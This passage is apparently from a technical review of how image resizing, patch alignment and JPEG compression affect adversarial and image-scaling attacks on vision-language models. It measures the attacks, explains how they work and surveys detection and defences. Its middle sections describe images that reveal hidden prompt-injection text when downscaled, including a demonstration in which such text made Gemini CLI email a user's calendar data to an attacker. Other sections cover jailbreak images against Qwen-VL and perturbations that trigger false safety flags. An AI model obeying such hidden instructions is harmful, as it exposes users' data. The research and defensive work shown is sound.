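Pillow's bilinear output scored 0.64, PyTorch's bilinear output 4.36 and nearest-neighbour output 7.43. Scores for recent image generators typically differ by less than 1 on the same dataset. The reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that colour values typically differ by about 1.3 levels between Pillow's bilinear and bicubic outputs, and by about 3.3 levels between PyTorch's bilinear and Pillow's bicubic outputs. Omitting antialiasing had a larger effect than switching between two antialiased kernels.

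The number of resizes also matters. Shocher shows that halving an image twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. With the widened triangle, two halvings spread each output pixel's weights over ten source pixels per row, while a single reduction uses eight and gives more weight to the middle ones. He also shrank 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one to five steps. With common software libraries, the pixels and some of an image classifier's predictions changed with the number of steps. A test that runs only the model's own resize therefore uses the wrong pixels if a website shrinks the upload first.

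### Three experimental set-ups

Experimenters handle resizing in three main ways, and the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) answer different questions.

**Optimizing the encoder-sized tensor.** The simplest method skips the resize and optimizes an array that already has the encoder's input size. Its ASR shows whether the encoder and language model are vulnerable to a perturbation at that resolution, but not whether resizing an ordinary photograph can produce that perturbation.

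An attacker working on the tensor can use perturbations that an attacker with the same size limit on the file cannot produce, as the table of kernels shows. For example, the tensor attacker can add stripes one pixel wide that alternate between +8 and −8 levels. If the software halves images with an antialiased bilinear kernel, changing each pixel of the larger photograph by up to 8 levels can produce such stripes at no more than ±4.

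An attacker can avoid resizing by saving the tensor as an image of exactly the encoder's input size, such as a 336×336 PNG for LLaVA-1.5. The tensor-level and file-level results then differ only because of rounding. However, the ASR applies only to uploads of that size and does not predict success with a large photograph or with a screenshot whose size the attacker cannot choose.

**Optimizing the original image through the resize.** Here the attacker changes the full-size image and runs the resize at every optimization step. With z for the resized image and L for the attacker's loss, the chain rule gives

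$$\nabla_x L = K^{\top}\,\nabla_z L$$

The transpose of the resize's weight matrix spreads the gradient at each encoder pixel over the source pixels that contribute to it. The gradient is zero along any direction that the resize erases, so gradient steps change the image only in ways that survive the resize.

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up against agents that operate web pages from screenshots. As in Aichberger and colleagues' work, a differentiable resize replaced the model's own during optimization.

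The stand-in has to match the real resize closely. For example, a fixed-width bilinear resize might stand in for an antialiased one on an image that shrinks to a quarter of its width and height. The stand-in uses 4 of every 16 source pixels, so the gradient reaches only those 4. Brightening them by 8 levels raises the stand-in's output by 8 levels but the real resize's output by only 2. An ASR measured through the stand-in would be far too high. If the final test runs the real resize on a saved file, the ASR is a file-level result, valid for the image dimensions and resizing software tested.

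**Optimizing at encoder size and then enlarging.** An attacker may also optimize the small tensor, enlarge it and upload the larger image, or enlarge only the perturbation and add it to the original photograph. With U for the enlargement, the model receives

$$Kx + KU\delta$$

The perturbation δ reaches the model unchanged only if shrinking (K) reverses the enlargement (U), so that KUδ = δ. Shocher points out that common kernels generally fail this condition. Copying each pixel into a block and then averaging each block satisfies it at whole-number factors, but copying followed by an antialiased bilinear reduction does not. In the half-size example, the bilinear reduction turns one-pixel stripes of ±8 into ±4.

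Success in this set-up is good evidence that a file can carry the attack, provided the test runs the model's real software. We learn little about the model from a failed attack, because enlarging and shrinking the image may have damaged the perturbation.

There is little direct evidence on how much attackers gain by accounting for the resize. *Seeing No Evil* found that resizing noticeably lowered the ASR of an attack on Qwen-VL, but that shows only the loss when attackers ignore it. *Steal the Patch Size* comes closer to measuring the gain. It used three open image encoders to compute perturbations of at most 8 levels, meant to make commercial models assign 1,000 photographs to a chosen wrong class. The baseline attack used random crops and flips but did not account for the commercial models' image handling. Adding an estimate of that handling raised the ASR from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o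 and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7.

The gain does not measure pipeline awareness alone, because the improved attack was also optimized to fail when the image passed through the other model's processing. The attack aimed at GPT-4o cut the ASR on Claude 3.7 to 4.5%, and the one aimed at Claude 3.7 cut the ASR on GPT-4o to 62.5%. The main comparison does not include an attack without this second objective. It does show that, with the same open encoders and size limit, changing the processing steps in the optimization can shift the two models' results in opposite directions.

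### Fixed sizes, tiles and native resolution

A fixed-size encoder resizes every image to the same dimensions, so larger images lose more detail. LLaVA-1.5 leaves a 336-pixel square unchanged but shrinks a 672-pixel square to half its width and a 1,344-pixel square to a quarter. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel reaches the encoder intact in the smallest image and disappears from the other two. Papers that test such a model need to report the dimensions of the image files, because "336×336 input" could describe any of the three.

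Many tiling models add a thumbnail of the whole picture to the tiles, so the model receives the same image at two scales. For VisualPRM-8B, Cakiroglu and colleagues used an image that the software reduced to half size for the tiles and to a sixth for the thumbnail. They needed a pattern with values up to 7 to erase it at both scales, compared with 3 for the half-size resize alone. Many fine perturbations would partly survive in the tiles but almost disappear from the thumbnail, so the model would receive both an attacked view and a nearly clean one.

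Native-resolution models keep the picture close to its original size but still have to fit it to their patches. Qwen2.5-VL merges 14-pixel patches in two-by-two blocks, so it rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28, as Wang and colleagues describe. The 1,200×800 photograph becomes 1,204×812.

This small stretch affects some parts of the image more than others. The sampling points drift relative to the source pixels by 4 pixels across the width and 12 down the height. The resized value is nearly the original where a sampling point falls on a source pixel, but midway between two pixels, bilinear and bicubic kernels weight both sides equally and cancel an alternating pattern. Vertical stripes one pixel wide would fade out and return four times across the photograph, and horizontal ones twelve times from top to bottom.

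An image goes through unchanged if its sides are multiples of 28 and its total pixel count is within the model's limit. Other sizes are resized. For example, the processor of the earlier Qwen2-VL shrinks a 512-pixel square to 504 pixels per side. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches and needs multiples of 32. Images with sides divisible by 224 satisfy both rules, so comparing the two generations on them rules out resizing as an explanation for any gap. The comparison does not show how either model handles other sizes.

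### Where the patch borders fall

A resize can preserve a perturbation but shift it relative to the patches. In the stretched photograph, the part of an attack near the right edge moves 4 pixels and the part near the bottom moves 12, which is most of a 14-pixel patch.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, measured the effect of such shifts on image classifiers that divide pictures into 16-pixel patches. They optimized a 16-pixel square, with any colours allowed, to cover exactly one patch. On the classifier DeiT-small, it caused errors on 61.5% of images that the model had previously classified correctly. They then moved the finished square without optimizing it again:

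| Horizontal or vertical shift | Errors on DeiT-small | Errors on DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | about 0.3% | 2.3–2.5% |
| 16 pixels, exactly one patch | 8.1–8.4% | 28–29% |

Moving the square removes much of its effect even when it stays aligned with the patches, but a one-pixel shift removes far more because the pattern depends on that alignment.

The penalty for misalignment is much smaller when the attacker knows the alignment. When Gu and colleagues put the square in a random position and optimized it there, the error rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for an aligned square. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares aligned squares with squares centred on a corner where four patches meet. Aligned squares raised the error measure of a normally trained DeiT-small much further, but the model got no answers right under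 attack with either placement.

These experiments used small squares on image classifiers, and perturbations spread over a whole picture may behave differently. Patch borders also appear to affect vision-language models when there is no attack. In *Steal the Patch Size*, open and commercial models counted the cells of a coloured grid less accurately when the cell edges lined up with the patch borders, because no patch then contained an edge.

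Shifting an image can change a model's answer even when the image is clean. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction and kept the worst result for each image. Two standard vision transformers lost 25% and 14% of their normal accuracy, while versions designed to tolerate shifts lost 2% or less. An experiment on shifted attacks therefore needs a control with equally shifted clean images, especially if it counts any changed answer as a success.

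### A change in the default software

Many experiments on open models load images through Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its image processors used to rely mainly on Pillow, but now use torchvision by default. According to a warning in the library, the faster processors would become the default in version 4.52, even for models saved with the older kind. A user of the model-serving program vLLM quoted the warning in *What means “using a slow image processor?*: "This will result in minor differences in outputs."

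According to Hugging Face's current *Image processors* documentation, the library uses torchvision if it is installed and Pillow otherwise. Newer models support only torchvision, but the company keeps the Pillow version for older models so that users can reproduce the original outputs exactly. Two teams running the same script on the same older model could therefore give it slightly different pixels if only one has torchvision installed.

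The kernel can also differ. Four older models, Chameleon, Flava, Idefics3 and SmolVLM, use Lanczos resizing. Torchvision versions up to 0.27 replace Lanczos with bicubic, so the library defaults to Pillow for these models with those versions. With later versions, which support Lanczos, it defaults to torchvision. An experimenter who forces torchvision on an older version gets bicubic resizing instead of Lanczos.

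The effect of resizing on simple perturbation patterns can be calculated. Bicubic resizing to half size removes the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 at any strength. Lanczos resizing leaves a trace of about 2.5 levels when the pattern changes some pixels by 60 levels.

Searches of the literature have found no study that measures how the change from Pillow to torchvision affects ASR. The linear description of resizing at least shows what such a study would have to separate. With K₁ and K₂ for the two resizes, the model's input changes, apart from rounding, by

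$$(K_1-K_2)\,x + (K_1-K_2)\,\delta$$

The first term is a small change to the clean picture, and the second is a change to the perturbation itself. If both processors use the same kernel with antialiasing, their outputs probably differ by little more than rounding. Most attacks with a limit of 8 levels should survive that, although one that must produce an exact sentence and relies on a narrow minimum might not. If the kernel or the antialiasing also changes, the figures from Parmar and colleagues suggest typical differences of one to three levels on natural photographs. Differences that large make the processor a plausible cause when a published attack on an older model fails to reproduce. Running the same saved files through both versions, with clean images as a control, would show whether the processor is responsible for a particular failure.

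## Images whose content changes when they are downscaled

Shrinking an image usually weakens a perturbation, but attackers can also exploit the shrinking. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker prepares a picture that looks harmless at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk to the model's input size. The attacker has to know the software's resizing method and target size, but does not need access to the model's weights.

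### How a few pixels decide the result

When software shrinks an 896×896 image to 224×224 by nearest-neighbour sampling, it copies every fourth pixel in each direction, so it reads 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels, or one in sixteen. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the small image completely, while the rest still show the original photograph to anyone who opens the file. Because the altered pixels are so thinly scattered, the changes can be 100 levels or more, far above the usual limit of about 8.

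Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to this sparse sampling. They bound the share r of source pixels that a resize uses by

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where β is the factor by which the image shrinks and σ is the width of the kernel in source pixels, horizontally and vertically. With a fixed kernel, the share falls with the square of the factor, so an attacker can lower it by submitting a larger image. The table applies the kernel widths they found in three libraries to an image that shrinks to an eighth of its width and height. Later versions of the libraries may differ.

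| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 6.25% | 6.25% | all pixels |
| Bicubic | 25% | 25% | all pixels |
| Area averaging | all pixels | all pixels | all pixels |

Larger reductions also make the changes harder to see. If the sampled pixels change by 100 levels and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is 25 levels at a fourfold reduction and 12.5 at an eightfold one. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as two images become more alike, is then about 20 and 26 decibels, respectively. Quiring and colleagues treat values above 25 as a strong match and values below 15 as a failure to hide the changes.

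Area averaging gives every source pixel the same weight, which makes it much harder to hide content that appears only after downscaling. To darken the average of a 4×4 block from 200 to 50, an attacker has to turn 12 of its 16 pixels black, and a viewer would notice. Antialiased bilinear and bicubic kernels weight pixels unevenly, but their windows overlap, so a change made to set one output pixel also alters its neighbours.

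### Controlling the small image and hiding the change

Lohn dates the discovery of the attack to 2017. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) was the first full study of it. In one example, a 672×224 picture looked like a sheep, but a sample program from the deep learning framework Caffe shrank it to 224×224 and classified it as a white wolf. This was correct because the smaller image showed a wolf, so the attack would work even on a classifier that resists every ordinary perturbation.

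Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all the default resizing methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were vulnerable. Their images also fooled commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, although the companies did not disclose their resizing settings. Baidu's service labelled a picture of a sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

Quiring and colleagues built attacks from 600 pairs of photographs, with reductions between twofold and tenfold. They first checked whether a classifier recognized the hidden picture after resizing. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time against Pillow's bilinear resizing and more often against every other library and method tested this way. They then asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size images, a separate question that a single success rate would not distinguish from the first.

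With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most attack images once the images were shrunk by more than a factor of five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing, they always spotted the hidden picture. The attack success rate for Pillow's bilinear method would be 87% if only the classifier's answer counted, but zero if the hidden picture also had to go unnoticed.

Attacks designed for the more robust methods did no better. An attack that allowed large changes to only a few pixels succeeded on none of 120 images with Pillow's bilinear resizing and on one with bicubic, and that one had obvious traces of the hidden picture. Two attacks on area averaging always produced the intended small image but never hid it. Their average PSNR was 8.6 and 6.7 decibels, and it rose only to 16 and 12 when the attacker could choose the best photograph for each hidden picture.

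For systems that have to keep a vulnerable resizing method, Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image before resizing it. Their median filter takes each pixel that the resize will use and replaces it with the median of nearby pixels that the resize will ignore. This restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of attack images. The filter began to fail only when attackers who knew about it could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

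These defences stop a resize from replacing one picture with another, but an attacker can still combine a weakness in the resize with one in the classifier, which takes a much less drastic change. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao and colleagues (2021) optimized attacks against the resize and classifier together, using only the model's decisions, and found most existing scaling defences ineffective.

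### Detecting a prepared image

Defenders may also want to detect attempted attacks, for example when they screen a public collection of images. The altered pixels sit at regular intervals, so they produce peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. *Decamouflage* (2020), an early detection framework, counted these peaks anywhere in the spectrum. Ordinary photographs can have such peaks too. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested this method on equal numbers of clean and attacked photographs, and its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

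The method Quiring and colleagues developed calculates where the frequency peaks should fall, given the image's size before and after resizing. It was 100% accurate when the attack changed the whole picture. They also repaired each image with the median filter and measured how much it changed, which was 99.8% accurate. When the attack altered only a small area, the best accuracy was 90% for frequency methods and 76% for methods that compare pixels. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade the frequency methods but not the pixel comparisons, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both. They tested photographs and small graphic marks, and their results may not carry over to hidden text.

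### Hidden instructions in commercial products

Hidden text became the main concern once models could read and act on it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material a model will process, hoping the model will follow them. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which showed that instructions invisible to people at full size could appear when a product shrank the image.

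The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a seemingly harmless picture, and text that appeared when it was downscaled made the model send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address. The model sent the data through a connector from Zapier, a service that links applications. The theft depended on both the resize and the connector's default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the resized image.

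Trail of Bits also demonstrated attacks on Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model, Gemini's web interface, the Gemini API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the downscaled one. Trail of Bits gave no success rates or numbers of attempts, so the demonstrations show that such attacks can work on these products, but not how reliably.

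Each attack depended on how the product resized images, because nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing require different attack images, as do different libraries' versions of the same method. Trail of Bits had to identify the method and implementation each product used before choosing an attack. An image prepared for one product may therefore fail on another, even if the second product's model would have followed the hidden instructions had they appeared.

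Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, and advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. If a product has to transform an image, the company says it should show the user what the model will receive, including in command-line and programming tools. It considers the strongest defence to be a general one against prompt injection, which prevents text inside an image from starting a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

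Google's response is known only from a news summary by AllMind. According to the summary, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider the problem a vulnerability in the product's default configuration, because a user first has to disable safeguards. This addresses the calendar demonstration, where the Zapier connector's defaults had turned off confirmation, but not the mismatch between the picture a user sees and the one the model receives.

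### Later measurements of success

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, adjusted an image over repeated attempts based on the model's responses. They report attack success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods, each tested in 100 trials on 20 images and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract instead gives 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt, but neither number appears in the results.

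Other figures in the paper also conflict. The faster search needed an average of 23.4 rounds per success, and each round queries the model, yet Zeeshan and Satti report 12.5 queries per trial. At their stated average of 26 seconds per query, the reported 127 seconds per success is enough time for only about five queries. They call the changes imperceptible, but the average distances correspond to about 18 and 22 levels, or a PSNR of 23 and 21 decibels, and they report no test with human viewers. They also don't report testing the altered images without downscaling, so a changed answer could come from the added noise rather than from downscaling. The paper is weak evidence for any particular success rate.

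Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, ran a larger and more careful test. They generated 300 textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, with hidden instructions, and finalized the images before querying any of the four commercial models. They asked each model to describe a scene and report any text in it, once at 512×512 pixels and again after shrinking. Another model then compared each answer with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the tested model missed the instruction at full size and recovered it from the small image.

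| Width and height after shrinking | Average ASR over four models |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

At 64 pixels, the models' results ranged only from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Zhao and colleagues describe this size as a stress test and do not assume that deployed products shrink images this much. At 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, the attack rarely worked. In a separate test, web agents noticed the hidden instructions more often but took the attacker's intended action in only about 4% of cases.

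These images seem to work differently from those of Xiao and colleagues. The text has to survive averaging, so it probably lies in broad areas of light and dark, with fine texture disguising it at full size. Antialiasing would remove the texture and leave the text. That would explain why, as Trail of Bits warned, a resizing method that defeats the older attack is not a complete defence. Five generic image transformations also gave little protection. A detector that checks whether an image's content is consistent across sizes cut the ASR from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against attackers who had one round to adapt to the detector, it cut the ASR from 42.5% to 15.0%, and it rejected none of the matched clean images.

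Zhao and colleagues measured concealment by whether a model reported the text, and they make no claim about whether people could read it. A person might well have read some of the instructions that the models missed at full size.

### Two images that reach the model as the same numbers

Resizing can also remove content that a person sees plainly. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu and colleagues, September 2026) presents pairs of images in which one might show two marks and the other three, but both reach the model as the same array.

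Cakiroglu and colleagues first tested whether such pairs can exist for 20 configurations, each combining a released model's resizing method with a particular input and output size. They needed only the resizing settings and did not have to run the models. Pairs were possible in 17 configurations, all of which shrink the image by a factor of 2, 3, 4 or 6. For the other three, which shrink it by 1.5 or 2.5, the test ruled out pairs within the kind of pattern it considers. Four of the 20 configurations use sizes that differ from the model's defaults.

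They then built 45 pairs for three models, and all 45 produced identical inputs. None of the 147 controls did, including the 72 rounded patterns mentioned earlier. Decision scores were identical in the 18 scored pairs but differed in all 18 matched controls.

No model can do better than chance on such a pair. Let p₀ be the probability that it accepts a statement about the image where the statement is true, and p₁ the probability for the image where it is false. The average accuracy is

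$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_0 + 1 - p_1\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{when } p_0 = p_1$$

When the two inputs in a pair are identical, the two probabilities must be equal. If a fraction κ of the pairs in a test are identical, the highest possible score is 1 − κ/2. With 10% such pairs, even a perfect model can score at most 95%.

Chance-level accuracy does not show that preprocessing removed the marks that distinguish the two images. In some controls, the software did not shrink the image, so the marks reached the model. Its accuracy was still between 49.75% and 50.28%, although its decision scores for the two images differed.

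Natural images rarely meet the conditions, because few shrink by a whole-number factor, and none of the 200 benchmark images would. After Cakiroglu and colleagues resized the images to 896×896, which gives a factor of two, they could build pairs from 48 of them at their standard strength, and only 8 had clearly legible marks. They did not measure how often resizing causes ordinary errors by erasing the relevant detail. The guarantee also applies only to the exact pixel values, so it no longer holds after JPEG compression on the way to the model unless someone compares the arrays again.

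Area averaging defends well against hidden pictures but does not prevent these pairs. At whole-number factors it is the same as a box filter, and Cakiroglu and colleagues found patterns that the box filter erases at every factor they could reconstruct. A system that uses area averaging can therefore be safe from content that appears when an image is shrunk and still lose content that a person sees in the original.

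### What a human judge sees

Human judges usually look at the original file. If they mark "wolf" as wrong for the sheep picture, they count an error against a classifier that described its input accurately. Further training would not help, because any accurate classifier would also answer "wolf". A judge who sees only foliage may conclude that the model invented an instruction that downscaling revealed. If downscaling erased a mark, the judge may blame the model for miscounting when it never received that mark.

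A judge who also sees the processed image can distinguish these cases. That image is the right one for deciding whether the model described its input correctly, while the full-size image is still needed to test whether a user would notice the attack, as Quiring and colleagues did in their study with 36 people. The two processed images in each pair built by Cakiroglu and colleagues are identical, so a judge who saw only those could not tell which answer was supposed to be correct.

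## JPEG and other lossy image compression

Like resizing to fewer pixels, JPEG compression can weaken a perturbation enough to defeat an attack. It keeps the image's dimensions but stores fine detail less precisely. Published results vary widely. The attack on Qwen-VL in *Seeing No Evil* collapsed under a mild JPEG setting, while in another experiment a harsher setting lowered the ASR by only seven percentage points.

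### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour-difference values. The brightness is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Most encoders then average the colour-difference values over squares of 2×2 pixels, because people see less detail in colour than in brightness. Some encoders skip this step, called chroma subsampling, at high quality settings. Chroma subsampling removes a perturbation that alternates in colour from pixel to pixel without changing the brightness, however strong it is.

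Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform:

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other inputs. The 64 results, called coefficients, measure how much of each of 64 wave patterns the block contains. F(0,0) is eight times the block's average, and F(7,7) measures the pattern that alternates fastest both horizontally and vertically. The transform itself loses almost no information, since a decoder can reverse it.

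Most of the remaining loss comes from quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size Q(u,v) from an 8×8 quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the step size again, so the coefficient comes back as

$$\hat F(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

JPEG's quantization table has small steps for coarse patterns and large steps for fine ones, and the quality setting scales the whole table. In libjpeg, the most widely used JPEG library, lowering the quality from 90 to 50 raises the brightness step for the coarsest pattern, F(0,0), from 3 to 16 and the step for the finest, F(7,7), from 20 to 99. Other programs may use their own tables, so "quality 90" identifies the compression only if the software is also known.

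### A checkerboard at quality 90

Take a mid-grey block and add a checkerboard that raises one pixel by 1 level and lowers the next by 1, equally in all three colours. Its largest coefficient is

$$F(7,7) = \left(\frac{1}{2\sin(\pi/16)}\right)^2 \approx 6.6$$

JPEG divides one of the checkerboard's coefficients by its quantization step of 20 and gets 0.33, which rounds to zero. The other coefficients are also below half their steps, so the decoder returns a plain grey block.

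With changes of 2 levels, the coefficient is about 13.1. Dividing it by 20 gives 0.66, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores it as 20. The pattern survives, and its main coefficient is now about 1.5 times as large. Its shape has also changed because the smaller coefficients are gone. The changes are now about 5 levels in the middle of the block and almost zero at the corners.

A uniform brightening of the block is much easier to preserve, because all 64 pixels contribute to F(0,0) and its step is small. The table gives the strength at which each pattern starts to survive in a mid-grey block, using libjpeg's quantization table for brightness. Moving each pixel's brightness up or down by 8 levels at random typically changes each coefficient by about 8, so the last column counts how many of the 64 coefficients have a half-step below 8.

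| Quality | Checkerboard survives above | Uniform brightening survives above | Coefficients where a random 8-level pattern typically survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.8 levels | 0.13 levels | 64 |
| 90 | 1.5 levels | 0.19 levels | 43 |
| 75 | 3.8 levels | 0.5 levels | 21 |
| 50 | 7.5 levels | 1 level | 8 |

In a real photograph the original coefficients are rarely exactly zero, and a small change can push one over a rounding boundary. If the original value of F(7,7) is 8, adding 6.6 gives 14.6, which rounds to 20, whereas 8 would have rounded to 0. However, most fine-detail coefficients in photographs are close to zero, so rounding still usually deletes the change.

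If software recompresses a JPEG photograph with the same quantization table and block borders, the original coefficients are already almost exact multiples of the quantization steps. Rounding then removes a small perturbation added to the photograph. Resizing or cropping the photograph before recompression usually breaks this alignment.

### Structure matters more than amplitude

*Seeing No Evil* also tests several other transformations and a baseline attack. The baseline optimizes only the text that Qwen-VL produces. The improved attack also shifts the model's attention towards the image and away from the opening part of the prompt, which carries safety instructions or conversation formatting. For each attack, a single image had to work on 100 harmful prompts.

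| Change to the image before testing | ASR, baseline attack | ASR, improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Slight blur (3×3 pixels) | 8% | 9% |
| Shrinking to 0.9× and enlarging again | 7% | 10% |
| Cropping to the central 90% and enlarging | 9% | 7% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
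| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6% | 85% |
| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6% | 16% |

Noise at 0.02 and JPEG at quality 90 change the picture by similar amounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 typically moves each colour value by 5 levels and the brightness by about 3.4. For JPEG, if the rounding errors are spread evenly over each step, the typical brightness error is

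$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{64}\sum_{u,v}\frac{Q(u,v)^2}{12}} \approx 3.9 \text{ levels}$$

with libjpeg's table for quality 90. Photographs usually have a smaller error, because many of their fine coefficients are close to zero to begin with. Yet the improved attack kept an ASR of 91% under the noise and 6% under JPEG.

Noise probably does far less damage to the attack than a JPEG error of the same size because it is unrelated to the perturbation. Its effects on the model's response mostly cancel, as those of random rounding errors do, and the attacker's pattern stays in the image. But when JPEG rounds one of the pattern's coefficients to zero, the error is exactly the negative of that part of the pattern. At an amplitude of 0.05, or about 13 levels, the noise did defeat both attacks.

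Loss of fine detail cannot explain every result in the table, though. Lowering the brightness and contrast by 10% keeps a pattern at roughly nine-tenths of its strength, but it cut the improved attack's ASR to 16%. Cropping and resizing also shift the pattern relative to the patch borders. The attack images seem to work only within a narrow range, so many systematic changes break them, including JPEG compression. The baseline was even more fragile. Its ASR dropped to 6% when the brightness rose by 10%, while the improved attack kept 85%.

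These results come from one attack image per method. The reported error margins, such as 92.0 ± 2.7, match the ordinary sampling error for 100 prompts, so they do not cover differences between attack images. The paper does not give the perturbation size for this test, although its default is 16 levels. The table also has no row for an unaltered photograph. Both attacks succeed 5% or 6% of the time under JPEG at either quality, which may simply be how often Qwen-VL gives an unsafe answer to these prompts without any attack.

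### Attacks that survive compression, and one that mostly does not

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked safety filters instead of chat models. They altered harmless photographs by at most 8 levels so that Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's safety classifier for images and text, would flag them as unsafe. An attacker could spread such pictures online to make a service reject its customers' legitimate requests.

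The altered photographs triggered false alarms in 78.4% of tests with realistic user requests that the attackers had not used in optimization. The rate was 71.2% after JPEG compression at quality 75, 67.0% after Gaussian blur and 61.4% after average smoothing. Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack does not depend only on fragile fine detail. The arithmetic of JPEG supports this conclusion, because quality 75 removes most of the fine part of an 8-level pattern. The part that still triggered the classifier was probably in the coarser coefficients.

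In *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used perturbations to protect privacy. Their method, ReasonBreak, alters a photograph by up to 16 levels to stop a model from working out where it was taken. They measured the share of originally correct location guesses that the perturbation prevented. The table shows this share for the open model InternVL 3.0 at three JPEG qualities.

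| JPEG quality | Correct guesses lost, neighbourhood | Correct guesses lost, street block |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| 75 | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| 50 | 30.0% | 58.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as strong stability, but their samples appear to be small. A rate of 58.3% fits 7 lost guesses out of 12, and the change from 33.3% to 30.0% fits a difference of one guess out of 30. They also found that adding a line break to the prompt changed InternVL's answer, even with random sampling off, so a few lost guesses could come from the model's general instability. The lightest compression they tested was quality 95, so the loss between the uncompressed image and that setting is unknown.

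An attack on click coordinates fared much worse. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) used perturbations of at most 16 levels to attack OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and output the position to click. The untargeted attack succeeded if the click landed anywhere outside the correct button or field, and the targeted attack succeeded if it landed on an element the attacker chose.

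| Model and test | No compression | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, untargeted ASR | 75.1% | 19.6% |
| OS-Atlas, targeted ASR | 44.9% | 4.6% |
| OS-Atlas, accuracy on clean screenshots | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| UGround, untargeted ASR | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| UGround, targeted ASR | 62.7% | 3.8% |
| UGround, accuracy on clean screenshots | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Part of the 19.6% untargeted ASR that remains for OS-Atlas comes from JPEG damage rather than the attack. Ran and Zhao calculated ASR only on tasks that each model had solved with the original screenshot. OS-Atlas lost 4.95 points of clean accuracy, so compression alone must have broken at least 5.9% of those tasks. For UGround the minimum is only 0.9%. Ran and Zhao caution that they did not optimize the attack through the compression, so the tests do not establish that JPEG would stop an attacker who did.

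### Why the results differ so much

No study here varied one factor while holding the rest constant, so any explanation of the spread is an inference.

The size limit on the perturbation poorly explains which attacks survive JPEG compression. The false alarms in Llama Guard 3 Vision persisted with pixel changes of at most 8 levels, while the click attacks allowed changes of up to 16 levels and lost most of their success at the same JPEG quality.

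The attacker's goal probably matters more. A safety classifier only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", so an image that has moved well into the unsafe side can lose some of its signal without changing the label. A targeted click requires the model to output several correct digits in sequence. In the MissClick experiments, targeted attacks kept 6% to 10% of their original ASR and untargeted ones kept 23% to 26%, although JPEG's own errors slightly inflate the untargeted figures. The goal cannot be the only cause, because the attack in *Seeing No Evil* collapsed at a milder quality setting even though many different unsafe answers would have counted as a success.

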